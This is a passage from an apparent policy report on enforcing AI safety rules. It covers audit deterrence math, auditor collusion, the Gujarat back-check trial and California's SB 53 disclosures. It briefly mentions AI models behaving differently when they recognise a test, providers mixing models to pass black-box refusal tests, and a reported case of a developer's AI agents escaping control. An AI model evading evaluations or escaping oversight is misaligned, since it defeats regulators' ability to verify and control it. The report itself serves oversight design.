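Townsend showed that random audits can do better than audits that are certain to happen, because they cost less and the threat of an audit still keeps the borrower honest. If there were no limit to the punishment, the chance of an audit could fall almost to zero. This is attractive for a small agency, but Townsend assumed that audits are never wrong, and an AI regulator can't assume that.

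### The honesty condition

Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, trace the economics of deterrence to Gary Becker's 1968 work on crime. Becker's offender weighs the gain from an offence against the chance of detection and the severity of the punishment. The same reasoning gives a simple test of whether a fine can deter a false report:

1. A false report brings the company a gain, g. The company might release a model months earlier, for instance, or avoid an expensive safeguard.
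2. The regulator checks the report with probability p.
3. A check of a false report exposes it with probability d, the detection probability. The chance of being caught is therefore p × d.
4. A company that is caught pays a fine, F, so the expected fine is p × d × F.
5. Lying doesn't pay if the expected fine is at least as large as the gain:

**p × d × F ≥ g**

This assumes that the company cares only about its average profit, keeps the gain even if caught, and never pays a fine when it has told the truth.

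In this invented example, a company with annual turnover of $40 billion would gain $50 million from a false safety report. The table compares a fine of $1 million with one of 3% of turnover, which is $1.2 billion.

| Fine (F) | Chance of a check (p) | Detection probability (d) | Expected fine | Does honesty pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 1 | 1 | $1 million | No |
| $1.2 billion | 0.2 | 0.2 | $48 million | No, by a narrow margin |
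| $1.2 billion | 0.2 | 0.5 | $120 million | Yes |
| $1.2 billion | 1 | 0.02 | $24 million | No |

The $1 million fine would not deter the company from lying for a $50 million gain, even if the regulator caught every false report. If the company also lost the gain when caught, the fine could deter it, but only if the regulator caught at least 98% of false reports.

With the larger fine, the result depends on the quality of the check. The agency in the second and third rows examines one report in five. If each check has a 0.2 probability of detecting a lie, the agency narrowly fails to deter lying. At 0.5, it deters lying by a wide margin. Greater evaluator capacity raises this probability, though it doesn't necessarily let the agency check more reports.

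In the last row, an office reviews every report but has no means of testing them. It catches one false report in fifty, so even a fine of more than a billion dollars deters nobody. Legislators who respond to a scandal by ordering officials to review every filing would raise p when the problem is that d is too low.

The value of d can also differ widely between claims. Officials might catch 90% of false statements about a company's procedures but only 2% of false statements about what its model can do. Because a company can choose which false statement to make, the condition has to hold for each important claim separately, not just on average.

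*Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) uses a more detailed version of the condition to study claims for benefits and credit, assuming that audits always detect a false claim. In its model, the agency must audit claims for larger payments more often to keep every false claim equally unattractive. The paper also assumes that the penalty is at least as large as the payment, so nobody who expects an audit would lie. Real penalties are often that large. The paper's examples are Chinese fines of five to ten times the turnover from an unlicensed export, and a Virginia rule that makes toll evaders pay the toll plus a fee. A $1 million fine for a $50 million gain would be too small to meet this assumption.

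### What the condition leaves out

A company caught lying about safety may lose customers, staff and investors as well as having to pay the fine. If those losses came to $300 million in the example, the total penalty would rise to $1.5 billion. The agency with a detection probability of 0.2 would then succeed, because the expected penalty would be $300 million. Liability to people harmed by the model works in a similar way. But a company's reputation suffers only if someone exposes the lie, so reputation makes detection more valuable without replacing it.

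Whistleblowers add a way of being caught that doesn't depend on the probability of an official check, since an employee can expose a false report that officials never checked.

Honest error is harder to fit into this model. A fine can't deter a company from lying when it believes its own mistaken claim. The threat of a fine might still lead the company to test more carefully, depending on which mistakes the law excuses. The good-faith defence in the state laws also lowers d, because it makes a deliberate lie harder to prove.

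Suppose that a check wrongly condemns an honest company with probability e. Honest companies then face an expected fine of p × e × F, which reduces the deterrent to lying to p × (d − e) × F. In the third row of the table, where a check catches half of all false reports, a false-alarm rate of 0.3 would cut the deterrent from $120 million to $48 million, and lying would be profitable again. A test's detection probability therefore overstates how well it deters lying if the test also flags many true reports.

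Raising the fine can solve these problems only up to a point. Townsend's result is about unlimited punishment, but statutes cap fines, courts resist penalties out of proportion to the offence, and a company can't pay more than it has. The regulator also has to guess how much the company gains from the offence. In a close race between developers, releasing a model three months early could be worth far more than $50 million.

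### Auditors who can be bought

The analysis so far has assumed that an honest public agency checks the developer's reports. In Illinois the auditor will be a private firm that the developer chooses and pays, so the auditor's incentives also matter.

The standard model is Jean Tirole's *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1986). Its three parties would be, in the AI case, the government, the auditor and the company. The auditor sometimes obtains proof that the company has a problem, which it can hide but can't invent. The company would pay the auditor to hide the proof, and the auditor will accept if the payment is more than it would earn by reporting it. To prevent this, the government has to pay the auditor at least as much for reporting the proof as the company would pay to hide it. Honest auditing therefore costs the government more than the auditor's time, and the cost rises with how much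 the company would gain by hiding the proof.

A developer can influence an auditor without paying a bribe. An auditor that earns $2 million a year from a developer and hopes to keep the contract for ten years risks losing $20 million if the developer dislikes its report. The prospect of consulting work, or of jobs for the auditor's staff, has the same effect. Illinois bans fees that depend on the audit's result, but an auditor can still hope to be rehired. The ban also prevents the developer from paying a bonus for unfavorable findings, so a state that wanted to use Tirole's remedy would have to pay the bonus itself.

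Fred Kofman and Jacques Lawarrée studied a cheaper solution in *Collusion in Hierarchical Agency* (1993). A firm's owners can use an internal auditor, who costs little but may collude with the manager, or an external auditor, who is honest but expensive. They can rely mainly on the internal auditor and send in the external one at random. If the external auditor finds something the internal auditor concealed, both the internal auditor and the manager are penalized. The threat of a penalty discourages collusion without requiring an external audit every time.

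A *back-check* applies this idea to regulation by having a second party repeat part of an auditor's work to see whether the auditor reported truthfully. The honesty condition needs only small changes to cover it. Suppose the company in the example and its auditor agree, before filing, that the auditor will approve the false report. Together they gain $50 million, which they can divide as they like. A government team back-checks one audit in ten and would detect a false approval in half of those checks. If caught, the company would pay the $1.2 billion fine and the auditor would lose its licence, worth $40 million. Their expected loss is 0.1 × 0.5 × $1.24 billion, or $62 million, so the deal isn't worth making.

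The government in this example examines only a tenth of the audits, which is why the approach suits a regulator with few experts. But those experts have to be good, because with a detection probability of 0.2 instead of 0.5, the expected loss falls to about $25 million and collusion becomes profitable. A government that back-checks private auditors needs fewer skilled evaluators, but it still needs some. Kofman and Lawarrée also assume that the external auditor is honest. If the back-checkers hope to work for the company one day, the government faces the same risk of collusion with them. Researchers have since tried back-checks on real pollution auditors in India.

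### Auditors who stop looking

An auditor who takes no bribes may still do as little work as possible. Agarwal and colleagues' equations show a flaw in the obvious remedy, which is to pay auditors for each violation they find. They wrote their model for training AI systems, with one system solving problems and another deciding whether to audit the answers, but the mathematics applies equally to a company and an auditor.

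Suppose an audit costs the auditor $2 million and a discovered violation earns it a $10 million bounty. Auditing is worthwhile only if more than 20% of reports are false. If fewer are false, the auditor stops looking, and companies can start lying again. If more are false, the auditor looks hard and companies become careful. The only equilibrium is at exactly 20%, and Agarwal and colleagues found that behaviour doesn't generally settle there. A heavier fine for the company doesn't lower the 20%, but only reduces how much auditing is needed to keep companies indifferent between lying and telling the truth. A regulator can avoid this cycle by committing in advance to a fixed rate of checks and funding them whether or not they find anything.

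Paolo Bova, Alessandro Di Stefano and The Anh Han examined the same danger for AI in *Both Eyes Open* (2023). They modelled a market in which AI companies must buy oversight from private regulators, as some scholars have proposed. Companies choose how safely to behave, and regulators choose how much to invest in detecting unsafe behaviour. The model uses evolutionary game theory, in which companies and regulators gradually copy whatever has worked well for others instead of calculating the best plan.

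Bova and his co-authors compared two ways for a government to pay private regulators. Under "bounty incentives", a regulator earns the reward only for catching unsafe behaviour. Companies learn to behave safely when their regulator is capable, so a capable regulator catches nobody and earns nothing. Regulators then have no financial reason to invest in better tests, and safety suffers. Under "vigilant incentives", the government pays the regulator unless it discovers that the regulator missed unsafe behaviour it should have caught. A regulator then profits from being good at detection even when every company behaves safely.

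Always paying private regulators unless they missed something seems the better scheme, but it depends on the government discovering what they missed. Accidents will reveal some of these failures. To find a hidden capability that has not yet caused harm, the government needs someone who can test the model. Without such a person, it would pay private regulators even when they had missed such a capability.

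### When a test can separate good providers from bad

In all these models, compliance is a fact that a good enough check would reveal. Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026), in *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, asked whether some rules are impossible to enforce well however carefully a regulator tests. Their regulator has only *black-box* access, which means it can send inputs to an AI model and see the outputs but can't look inside. It also has a limited number of test results, so luck can affect the verdict, but the provider knows how its model performs.

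The regulator charges an entry fee, C, and offers licences whose value depends on the test results, up to a maximum, R. In a perfect scheme, a provider that breaks the rule stays out because it can't expect to earn back the fee, while a provider that complies enters because it can find a licence that earns more than the fee. A provider that enters is in effect betting that it complies, so the burden of proof falls on the party that knows most about its compliance.

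In the simplest version, a provider pays a fee C to apply for a licence worth R, which it receives only if its model passes a test. A provider with a bad model will be deterred from applying only if its chance of passing is no more than C/R. If the fee is $10 million and the licence is worth $1 billion, the test must pass no more than 1% of bad models for this to hold. A licence for a frontier model would be worth far more than the fee, so the test would have to be extremely reliable.

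Singh and colleagues proved that a perfect scheme exists only under a specific condition on the rule. The set of failing test patterns has to be closed and convex, which statisticians call a *credal set*. "Convex" means that any random mixture of two failing models must also fail. ("Closed" is a technical requirement about patterns at the boundary.)

Many sensible rules break this condition. Suppose a rule requires a model to refuse more than 80% of dangerous cyber requests and more than 80% of dangerous biology requests. Model A refuses 70% of the cyber requests and all the biology requests, and model B does the reverse. Both fail, but a provider that sends each request to A or B at random will refuse 85% of both kinds and pass, without having improved either model. If the regulator failed every such mixture, it would also fail a single well-built model that refuses 85% of both kinds, because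 the two look identical from the outside.

If the regulator cares about average refusals, it is fair to pass the mixture, which does refuse 85% of requests. But if the regulator wants to keep models like A off the market, the checklist can't do this through black-box testing alone. Singh and colleagues suggest accepting some unfair rejections or replacing the checklist with a weighted average across the subjects. The average makes the rule enforceable, but it lets strength in one subject offset weakness in another, which may be unacceptable for severe risks.

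Another test of the scheme used two image classifiers that had to tell waterbirds from landbirds. The first tended to rely on the background, since 95% of the waterbirds in its training data appeared against water. The second had been trained to rely less on such clues. With a fee of 15 units and a maximum licence value of 250, the second classifier's licence grew to the maximum as test results came in, while the first never recovered its fee. In a separate simulation, a regulator that tested against three forbidden patterns one at a time gave a licence to an equal mixture of all three.

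These demonstrations are small, far below the scale of a frontier model. The theory assumes that providers are rational and know how their own models will perform, but OpenAI didn't know how its own would perform on autonomy. It also assumes that test results represent how a model behaves in use. If a model recognised a test and behaved differently during it, the scheme would fail, and a regulator with only black-box access would have difficulty noticing.

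## Experiments with auditors, inspections and publicity in other industries

An auditor that depends on its client for work has an incentive to slant its reports in the client's favor. In theory, rechecking its work at random removes much of that incentive. Economists have tested this on auditors of factories in western India. Others have measured what happens when inspectors visit more often or when an agency publishes their findings.

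### Auditors of polluting factories

Since 1996, highly polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to file a yearly environmental audit. The factory hires and pays the auditor, who visits three times a year, samples the waste water and chimney gases, and reports to the factory and the state's pollution regulator. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes safeguards that look strict on paper. The regulator recertifies audit teams every two years, a team may audit at most 15 plants a year, and an audit firm may keep a client for only three years in a row. Auditors who file inaccurate reports can lose their certificates.

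Regulators, auditors and factory owners all told the researchers that the audit reports were unreliable. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper one at a typical textile plant would have cost the auditor about 40,000, so auditors were probably skipping many of the measurements.

Working with the regulator, Duflo and colleagues took all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions and moved a random 233 of them to a new system for 2009 and 2010. The other 240 went on hiring their own auditors. Under the new system:

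- the researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random
- a central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and leave a modest profit
- engineering colleges back-checked a random 20% of the auditors' readings, arriving unannounced, usually within a couple of weeks, to measure the same pollutants at the same places
- in the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks, from 35,000 rupees per audit for the least accurate quarter of auditors to 52,500 for the most accurate half.

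The colleges were not allowed to audit plants of this kind, so they had no future contracts to protect. Near the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked some plants under the old system, without warning the auditors or telling the regulator the results. This let the researchers compare, in both groups, what auditors reported with what was coming out of the plants.

| | Plant hires the auditor | New system |
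|---|---|---|
| Auditors' readings for particulates (dust and soot) that fell just below the legal limit | 73% | 39% |
| Back-check readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| False reports of compliance, all pollutants | 29% | about 5% |

"Just below" means between 75% and 100% of the limit. The last row is the gap between the share of readings that auditors reported as legal and the share back-checkers found legal. The new system cut false reports by about 80%.

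The result held within individual audit firms, so it didn't arise because better auditors volunteered for the new system. In the second year, 15 firms worked under both systems at once, and Duflo and colleagues found that the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as legal at a plant under the new system than at one under the old system.

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at the plants in both groups. Pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Nearly all of the improvement was in water pollution. The estimate is sensitive to a few very dirty plants in the comparison group, and it fell to 0.11 standard deviations when the researchers capped the top 1% of readings.

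The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed, because the dirtiest plants made most of the reductions and many of them were still over the limit afterwards. Owners of less polluting plants may have had little reason to clean up, even when auditors reported honestly, because they expected no serious penalty. According to the regulator's records, it threatened to close a plant or cut off its power more than 70% of the time when its inspectors found pollution more than ten times the limit, but less than 10% of the time when readings were less than 1.5 times the limit.

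The trial can't show which part of the new system made auditors more honest, because every plant in the new system got all of its parts. Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test each part separately, and they doubted that some parts would work alone. For example, if a central fund pays the auditor but the plant still chooses it, the plant can pick a lenient one. Without back-checks, an auditor could pocket the higher fee or pass some of it back to the client.

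Two comparisons hint at the separate effects of the parts of the package. The pollution levels that auditors reported rose by 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when the accuracy bonus began. Auditors also became more accurate at plants under the old system after a recent back-check, presumably because they realized that back-checks could happen there too. Neither comparison was randomized, and the 80% reduction is not evidence for adopting only the cheapest part of the package.

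The trial lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that back-checkers might eventually start colluding with auditors. They estimate the extra cost at about $1,300 per plant and the benefit at $7,300, but call these figures far from definitive. 3ie, which helped pay for the trial, reported that Gujarat's regulator was changing its rules in response.

### Two experiments with extra inspections

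Gujarat's regulator also has its own inspectors, and the same researchers ran a second experiment with inspections alongside the first. They hired recently retired staff of the regulator to make extra visits to a random half of the plants, which raised inspections from about two to four a year. The inspectors reported many more violations, but *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) found that compliance rose only slightly. An early report on the project, *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), estimated that pollution fell by about 0.1 standard deviations, too little to distinguish from no effect. The extra inspections may have had a small benefit that the experiment could not detect.

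The early report blamed the many steps between an inspection and a penalty. The 2018 paper emphasized which plants the inspectors visited. When the regulator chose where to go, it visited half the plants less than once a year, while those it expected to be the dirtiest might get ten visits. The experiment's extra visits were assigned at random, so many went to plants that the inspectors had chosen to leave alone. According to Duflo and colleagues, plants in the experimental group were more than twice as likely to be cited for a violation, but the regulator was no more likely to find extreme polluters, the plants it punishes severely. In a 2014 version of the paper, they estimated that an average inspection in the experimental group cost a plant about half as much as one in the comparison group.

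Duflo and colleagues then built a model of the regulator's behaviour and used it to simulate other policies. In the simulations, inspections that the regulator chose reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random inspections. This evidence is less direct than the experiment's because it depends on the model being right. They also concluded that the regulator had poor information about pollution, and that better monitoring would reduce emissions.

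Random inspections worked better in California. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 workplaces that the state's safety agency had picked at random for inspection with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not picked. Levine (2012) told Congress that the inspected firms had 9% fewer injuries and 26% lower injury compensation costs. The study found no effect on jobs, wages, sales or credit ratings. It covered only firms with a single plant, as Harvard's summary for managers (2012) notes, so it is weaker evidence about large companies with their own safety departments.

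Why did random visits reduce injuries in California but do little about pollution in Gujarat? There are at least three plausible reasons, and neither study can separate them:

- The Californian study compared an inspection with no inspection. In Gujarat, plants were already getting about two visits a year, so the experiment measured the value of a third and fourth.
- Gujarat's inspectors had already concentrated on the worst plants, so a random visit was unlikely to find a serious offender that they had missed. In California, the comparison was with firms that the random draw had passed over, so inspectors had not already picked out the worst of them.
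- An employer gains from fixing a safety hazard, because injuries cost it money. A factory owner pays for cleaner waste water, but most of the benefit goes to people downstream. An inspector who points out a problem may therefore be enough to change an employer's behaviour, while the factory owner waits to see if there is a penalty.

If these explanations are right, the number of inspections is a poor measure of oversight. An extra inspection is most useful when it finds something new and the firm has a reason to act on it.

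### Press releases about safety violations

An inspection can also influence firms that the inspector never visits, if they hear about it. In 2009 the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) began sending local newspapers press releases about workplaces with serious violations, normally when the penalties came to at least $40,000 (Johnson, 2022). An employer with a $41,000 penalty is much like one with a $39,000 penalty, but only the first was likely to be named in a press release. Researchers can therefore separate the effect of the publicity from the effect of the violation by comparing what happened around employers just above and just below the cutoff.

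*Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson 2020) used this cutoff to study how other workplaces responded to a press release. Those workplaces then complied much better with safety rules and had fewer injuries. Talking Biz News (2020) gives the improvement in compliance as 73%. Johnson calculated that OSHA would need 210 more inspections to achieve the same improvement as one press release.

The figure of 210 inspections measures how much publicity adds to an inspection that has already uncovered a serious violation. OSHA could not have used press releases in place of inspections, because each release reported what an inspector had found. In the honesty condition, publicity works like a heavier fine.

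Johnson's evidence suggests that employers improved because they feared a costly response from their workers. The effect may therefore depend on workers who read the news and have some bargaining power. The American Economic Association's account of the study raises the possibility that weaker unions and struggling local newspapers reduce it. Researchers also have compliance data only for workplaces that OSHA inspects, and a press release might change which ones it inspects. Johnson's online appendix examines this problem. The fall in injuries helps support the finding because it is a separate measure of safety.

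### The dispute over restaurant grades

In 1998, Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display their hygiene inspection results as a letter grade in the window. *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) found that inspection scores rose, customers began to respond to differences in hygiene, and hospital cases of food poisoning fell by about 20% compared with the rest of California. Customers moving to cleaner restaurants could not explain the whole fall, so the restaurants themselves seemed to have improved their hygiene. The study became a standard example of how disclosure can protect the public.

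Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, added more hospital data and new data on illnesses that doctors must report, and concluded that the data do not support the 20% result. One of the largest salmonella outbreaks in the state's history had hit Southern California in the years before grading began. When it ended, illness fell sharply across the region, including in counties that had not changed their grading. Ho and colleagues ran the same analysis on those counties, where it should have shown no effect, and found the same apparent effect. They also argued that Jin and Leslie had set up their statistical comparison incorrectly and left out the most common cause of food poisoning after salmonella.

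Jin and Leslie (2019) defended the original conclusion in their reply. They still found a marked fall in hospital cases in Los Angeles compared with central and northern California, but no significant fall compared with the rest of Southern California. Grading in Los Angeles may also have made restaurants in neighbouring counties cleaner, for example through chains that operate in several counties. But the end of a regional outbreak would produce the same pattern without any spillover. The reanalysis seems more convincing on this point, and the original result is too weak to support a case for disclosure.

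The evidence doesn't show whether grades prevented many illnesses or none. A handful of outbreaks caused most of the hospital cases, so the timing of a single outbreak can look like the effect of a policy. Ho and colleagues used methods that guarded against this, but those methods could not have detected even a substantial benefit.

Grades can also change how inspectors behave. Ho's earlier paper, *Fudging the Nudge*, studied more than 700,000 inspections in ten jurisdictions. The Transparency Policy Project reports that his research found grade inflation in San Diego and large inconsistencies between inspectors in New York. Publishing results puts more pressure on the people who decide them. A restaurant facing a B, for example, has a strong reason to argue with the inspector, who can avoid the argument by giving it an A.

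### Which results carry over to AI

The finding about auditors' incentives is probably the one that applies best to AI. Duflo and colleagues believe that the conflict of interest exists in every market for outside audits. Illinois has recreated it by letting AI developers choose and pay their auditors. Gujarat had two safeguards that the Illinois Act lacks, a limit on how long an auditor can keep a client and regular recertification, and its auditors still filed false reports on a large scale. The comparison is limited, however, because Gujarat's auditors competed to sell cheap paperwork to small factories, while a frontier AI developer can easily afford a real audit and a well-known audit firm has a reputation to lose. Duflo and colleagues accept that reputation matters more in a market with few auditors, but they cite recent American experience as evidence that it is not enough without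 oversight.

Back-checks are harder to copy for AI. In Gujarat, auditors and back-checkers used the same equipment and procedures, so a large difference between their readings was good evidence of a false report. Two honest teams testing an AI model can get very different results. UK AISI allowed itself up to 200 tries at each request when it attacked the Codex safeguards, and an auditor that allowed ten would truthfully report a lower success rate. An auditor paid a bonus for matching the back-check would then lose it because of a difference in method. The parties would have to agree on the method beforehand, and the company would have to keep the exact version of the model that the auditor tested. Simple facts, such as whether the company ran a test and what score it got, would be much easier to back-check than a judgment about autonomy.

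The small number of AI companies would weaken both back-checks and random assignment. A Gujarat team with the maximum of 15 plants made 45 visits a year and could expect about nine back-checks if all its plants were in the new system. At the same 20% rate, an AI auditor with one client and one report a year could expect one back-check every five years. A state could solve this by repeating a random fifth of the tests in every audit, instead of all the tests in a fifth of the audits. Random assignment is less effective with, say, five developers and three audit firms, because each auditor knows that it will soon audit the same developers again. It might also waste expertise if a new auditor needs months to learn a developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments for cases like this.

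The Indian trial was possible because the standards were already settled. The particulate limit was 150 milligrams per cubic metre of air, and neither the plant nor the auditor had any say in it. Under American state laws, AI developers write much of their own standard, so even an auditor with perfect incentives might only confirm that a company had kept a weak promise. Numerical limits and hundreds of plants also helped expose the fraud in India, because so many readings fell just below the limit that they looked suspicious even before any back-check. Frontier AI developers release too few models for such a pattern to show up.

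The most serious obstacle is that the harms AI laws are mainly meant to prevent are rare. Levine and colleagues could detect a 9% fall in injuries because injuries are common. Suppose an AI catastrophe has a 1% chance of happening each year and good audits would halve it. A government would expect one catastrophe a century without audits and one every two centuries with them, so it could not learn from the record whether the audits worked. Food poisoning is far more common, and researchers still disagree about restaurant grades after twenty years. A regulator can, however, find out whether reports are true without waiting for a catastrophe. Researchers could measure the fall in false reports in Gujarat within two years, and a government could measure the same thing for AI wherever it can repeat a developer's tests.

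The evidence on inspections favours letting skilled officials choose what to check. An AI regulator already knows which few companies matter, so it would mostly be choosing which claims to test. But Gujarat's inspectors had long experience of the plants, and a new agency shouldn't assume its guesses are as good as theirs. It would be sensible to keep some checks random, to find problems nobody suspected and to stop companies from predicting which claims are safe to exaggerate.

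Johnson's figure of 210 inspections almost certainly doesn't apply to AI. It comes from a setting in which one press release could influence many workplaces, while a release about one frontier developer can influence only a few others. Frontier developers are also constantly in the national news, so an official announcement would add less. But their employees are scarce and can easily find other jobs, so a company has to take their reaction seriously. If employees' reactions drive the effect, publicity could work well on AI developers even though each release would influence few companies.

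But OSHA's press releases and the Los Angeles grades both publicized what a government inspector had found. The transparency reports that California requires contain a company's own account of its models, and none of these studies tested whether publishing such reports makes anyone safer. A closer equivalent would be for CAISI or UK AISI to publish the failures they find and name the companies.

Finally, accurate reports reduced pollution in Gujarat because the regulator used its powers. In the year before the trial, it had cut off utilities to about one plant in ten. The EU can restrict or recall a model, so an honest audit there could cost a developer a great deal. In Illinois, the state that requires the audits, a developer with a bad report risks only a fine that is tiny compared with its revenue.

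## What disclosure and compute reporting have told regulators

SB 53 took effect in California only in January 2026, so most of what researchers know about AI disclosure comes from documents that companies published voluntarily. Several teams have graded these documents on how much the companies said and how precisely they said it, because the teams could not check whether it was true.

### What companies publish about themselves

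Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the safety frameworks of twelve companies against 65 weighted criteria, which they adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

These low scores came from strict graders, one of whom had led the earlier work that the criteria came from. A more telling figure is the 54% that a company would score if it copied, on each criterion, the best practice already adopted by any of the twelve. The gap was widest in governance, where the best existing practices together would score 75% and the median company scored 20%. Seven of the twelve scored zero for internal audit.

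For an official who has to enforce a framework, the wording matters more than the total score. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important decisions, including whether to pause development. All scored below 25% for stating how much risk they would accept. Several measured their risk against that of their competitors, so standards could fall across the industry without any company breaking a commitment. Stelling and colleagues concluded that outsiders would often be unable to tell whether a company had kept its word. A state can sue a company for breaking its framework, but a commitment only to consider something is hard to break. The threat of a lawsuit may also encourage companies to write vaguer frameworks.

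The study scored whether a commitment appeared in the document, not how good it was or whether the company acted on it. A company's score may therefore understate or overstate how careful it is in practice.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by academic researchers, scores developers on 100 indicators, from the data used to build a model to the model's effects after release. The average score in the December 2025 edition was 40 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. The average may have fallen partly because the researchers added new indicators and scored Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. Even so, the result is a reason not to rely on voluntary openness increasing over time. Companies disclosed least about their training data, their training compute and how people use their models.

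AI vendors often disclose little about training data and performance, even to potential customers. Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure or Marketing?*, studied the FactSheet, a form with 23 open questions that American state and local governments ask AI vendors to complete. They scored 39 completed forms on a three-point scale and interviewed 19 vendors and officials. Vendors did best at explaining what their product was for, with 16 of the 39 getting full marks. Twenty-two got the lowest mark on training data. Twenty-one reported no performance results, although 18 of those named a measure, such as accuracy. One vendor claimed 90% accuracy "based on internal testing" but didn't describe the test.

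The interviews help to explain this. The governments put completed forms in a searchable public register, so vendors treated them as advertising. One vendor wanted to "maximize the eyeballs" on its form. Vendors also worried about competitors and legal risk. The coalition of governments behind the form mainly checked that vendors had filled it in, not that the answers were accurate.

In Grossman's theory, buyers treat a missing result as a bad one, which forces sellers to reveal nearly everything. The FactSheet vendors evidently didn't expect buyers to react that way, and they were probably right. Readers are suspicious of a missing result only if they know it should be there, and both vendors and officials told Kuehnert and colleagues that agencies may lack the expertise to interpret technical detail. Most of the vendors interviewed were small firms selling products such as survey analysis,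 and they faced no fine for leaving an answer blank. Frontier developers under SB 53 will write more, but they face the same pressure to present good news.

The forms worked better as a starting point for questions. When a vendor claims to control bias through "a mandatory human review process", for example, a buyer can ask how that process works. A regulator that can ask such questions and insist on answers will learn more from the forms than one that only receives them.

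Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, looked at laws that require companies to describe their training data, such as California's AB 2013. They describe three fallacies behind such laws:

- *The specification gap.* Lawmakers ask for information that can't serve their purpose. A summary can state that a dataset contains personal information, but someone who wants to know whether their own records are in it needs a way to search the data.
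- *The enforcement gap.* Nobody makes sure that the disclosures are accurate. A model can memorize a text without ever repeating it, so testers can't reliably work out from its answers what it learned from. No amount of questioning a model will show whether people consented to the use of their data.
- *The impact gap.* An accurate disclosure may change nothing, because the public doesn't understand it or the developer has no reason to act differently.

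This argument is based on earlier research on disclosure, including food labels, rather than on measurements of what AI laws have done. But one of its technical points about training data also applies to safety reports. If a company lists its datasets, a tester with access to them has some methods for checking that the company used them. Finding out what the company left off the list is much harder, because the tester doesn't know what to look for. Similarly, an official may be able to confirm that a company ran the safety tests it published without knowing which tests it left out.

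### The first year of SB 53

Governor Newsom signed SB 53, a transparency law, as a compromise after vetoing a bill in 2024 that would have required outside audits and a shutdown mechanism (CalMatters, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026).

Most of the public record of the California law's first year is on the companies' own websites. Companies send their summaries of risk from internal use to the state's Office of Emergency Services confidentially. As of February 2026, the office had not released its official system for incident reports and was giving companies contact details to use in the meantime, according to Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. Outsiders can't tell how many reports have arrived since then or what officials did with them. From 2027, the office must publish an anonymized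 summary of incidents each year.

The best-known accusations of a breach come from the Midas Project. In the Codex dispute, it argued that OpenAI could not prove its new model lacked autonomy when an older, weaker model already led global rankings for completing tasks on its own. Nolan reported that Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode told followers that the wording OpenAI called ambiguous seemed clear to him.

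The group also accused OpenAI of not following its own framework. In May 2026 OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework to meet the requirements of SB 53. It committed the company to placing each new model in one of three risk tiers for each of four dangers: cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full model in July and GPT-6 Astra in September without publishing a tier for any of them. OpenAI again said it was confident that it complied. It said its older Preparedness Framework was the foundation of its approach, and that the new document explained how its practices match legal requirements. OpenAI did rate Astra under the older framework, and gave it the highest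 rating for cyber risk. But the Midas Project says that framework contains no assessment of loss of control, the danger that OpenAI's escaped agents had just demonstrated.

As in the Codex dispute, the Midas Project needed only to read what OpenAI had published. OpenAI may have assigned the tiers without publishing them. If so, the legal question would be whether it had to publish them.

The state has given little public sign of how it views these accusations. In *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), the California Attorney General's Office said that it was monitoring the industry's compliance with state law in general. Its lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack relies at least partly on much older laws. The caption of its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the unfair-competition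 and public-nuisance statutes and doesn't mention SB 53. SB 53 could still come into the case, because California's unfair-competition law also covers business practices that break other laws. Neither of the older statutes requires fifty deaths or a billion dollars of damage. The Associated Press reports that the attorney general also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the practices he objects to. That could cost the company far more than SB 53's maximum of $1 million per violation.

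The suit's deception claim contrasts OpenAI's published assurances of strict control with what its agents did. A company's public statements can therefore become evidence against it, even when no disclosure law required them.

*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report that Scott Singer led for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, calls SB 53 a critical first step. It says California still needs more capacity for evaluating models, enough information about serious incidents, and a response to *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI takes over developing better AI. The report also says the SB 53 approach lets government bodies verify what companies claim. That describes the law's aim better than its text, which gives no agency the right to test a model.

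Newsom's panel of four experts published its recommendations, which address the same gaps, eight days later. The panel recommends that the state, rather than the companies, set baseline safety standards, and that companies be required to undergo independent testing during training, development and deployment, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). It also wants a broader duty to report incidents, with 48 hours to report a critical one instead of 15 days, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026). Those changes would need legislation.

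### Incidents that a company has to notice first

In August 2026 OpenAI learned of an incident involving the online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It reported the incident to Australia on 10 September, between 10 and 40 days later.

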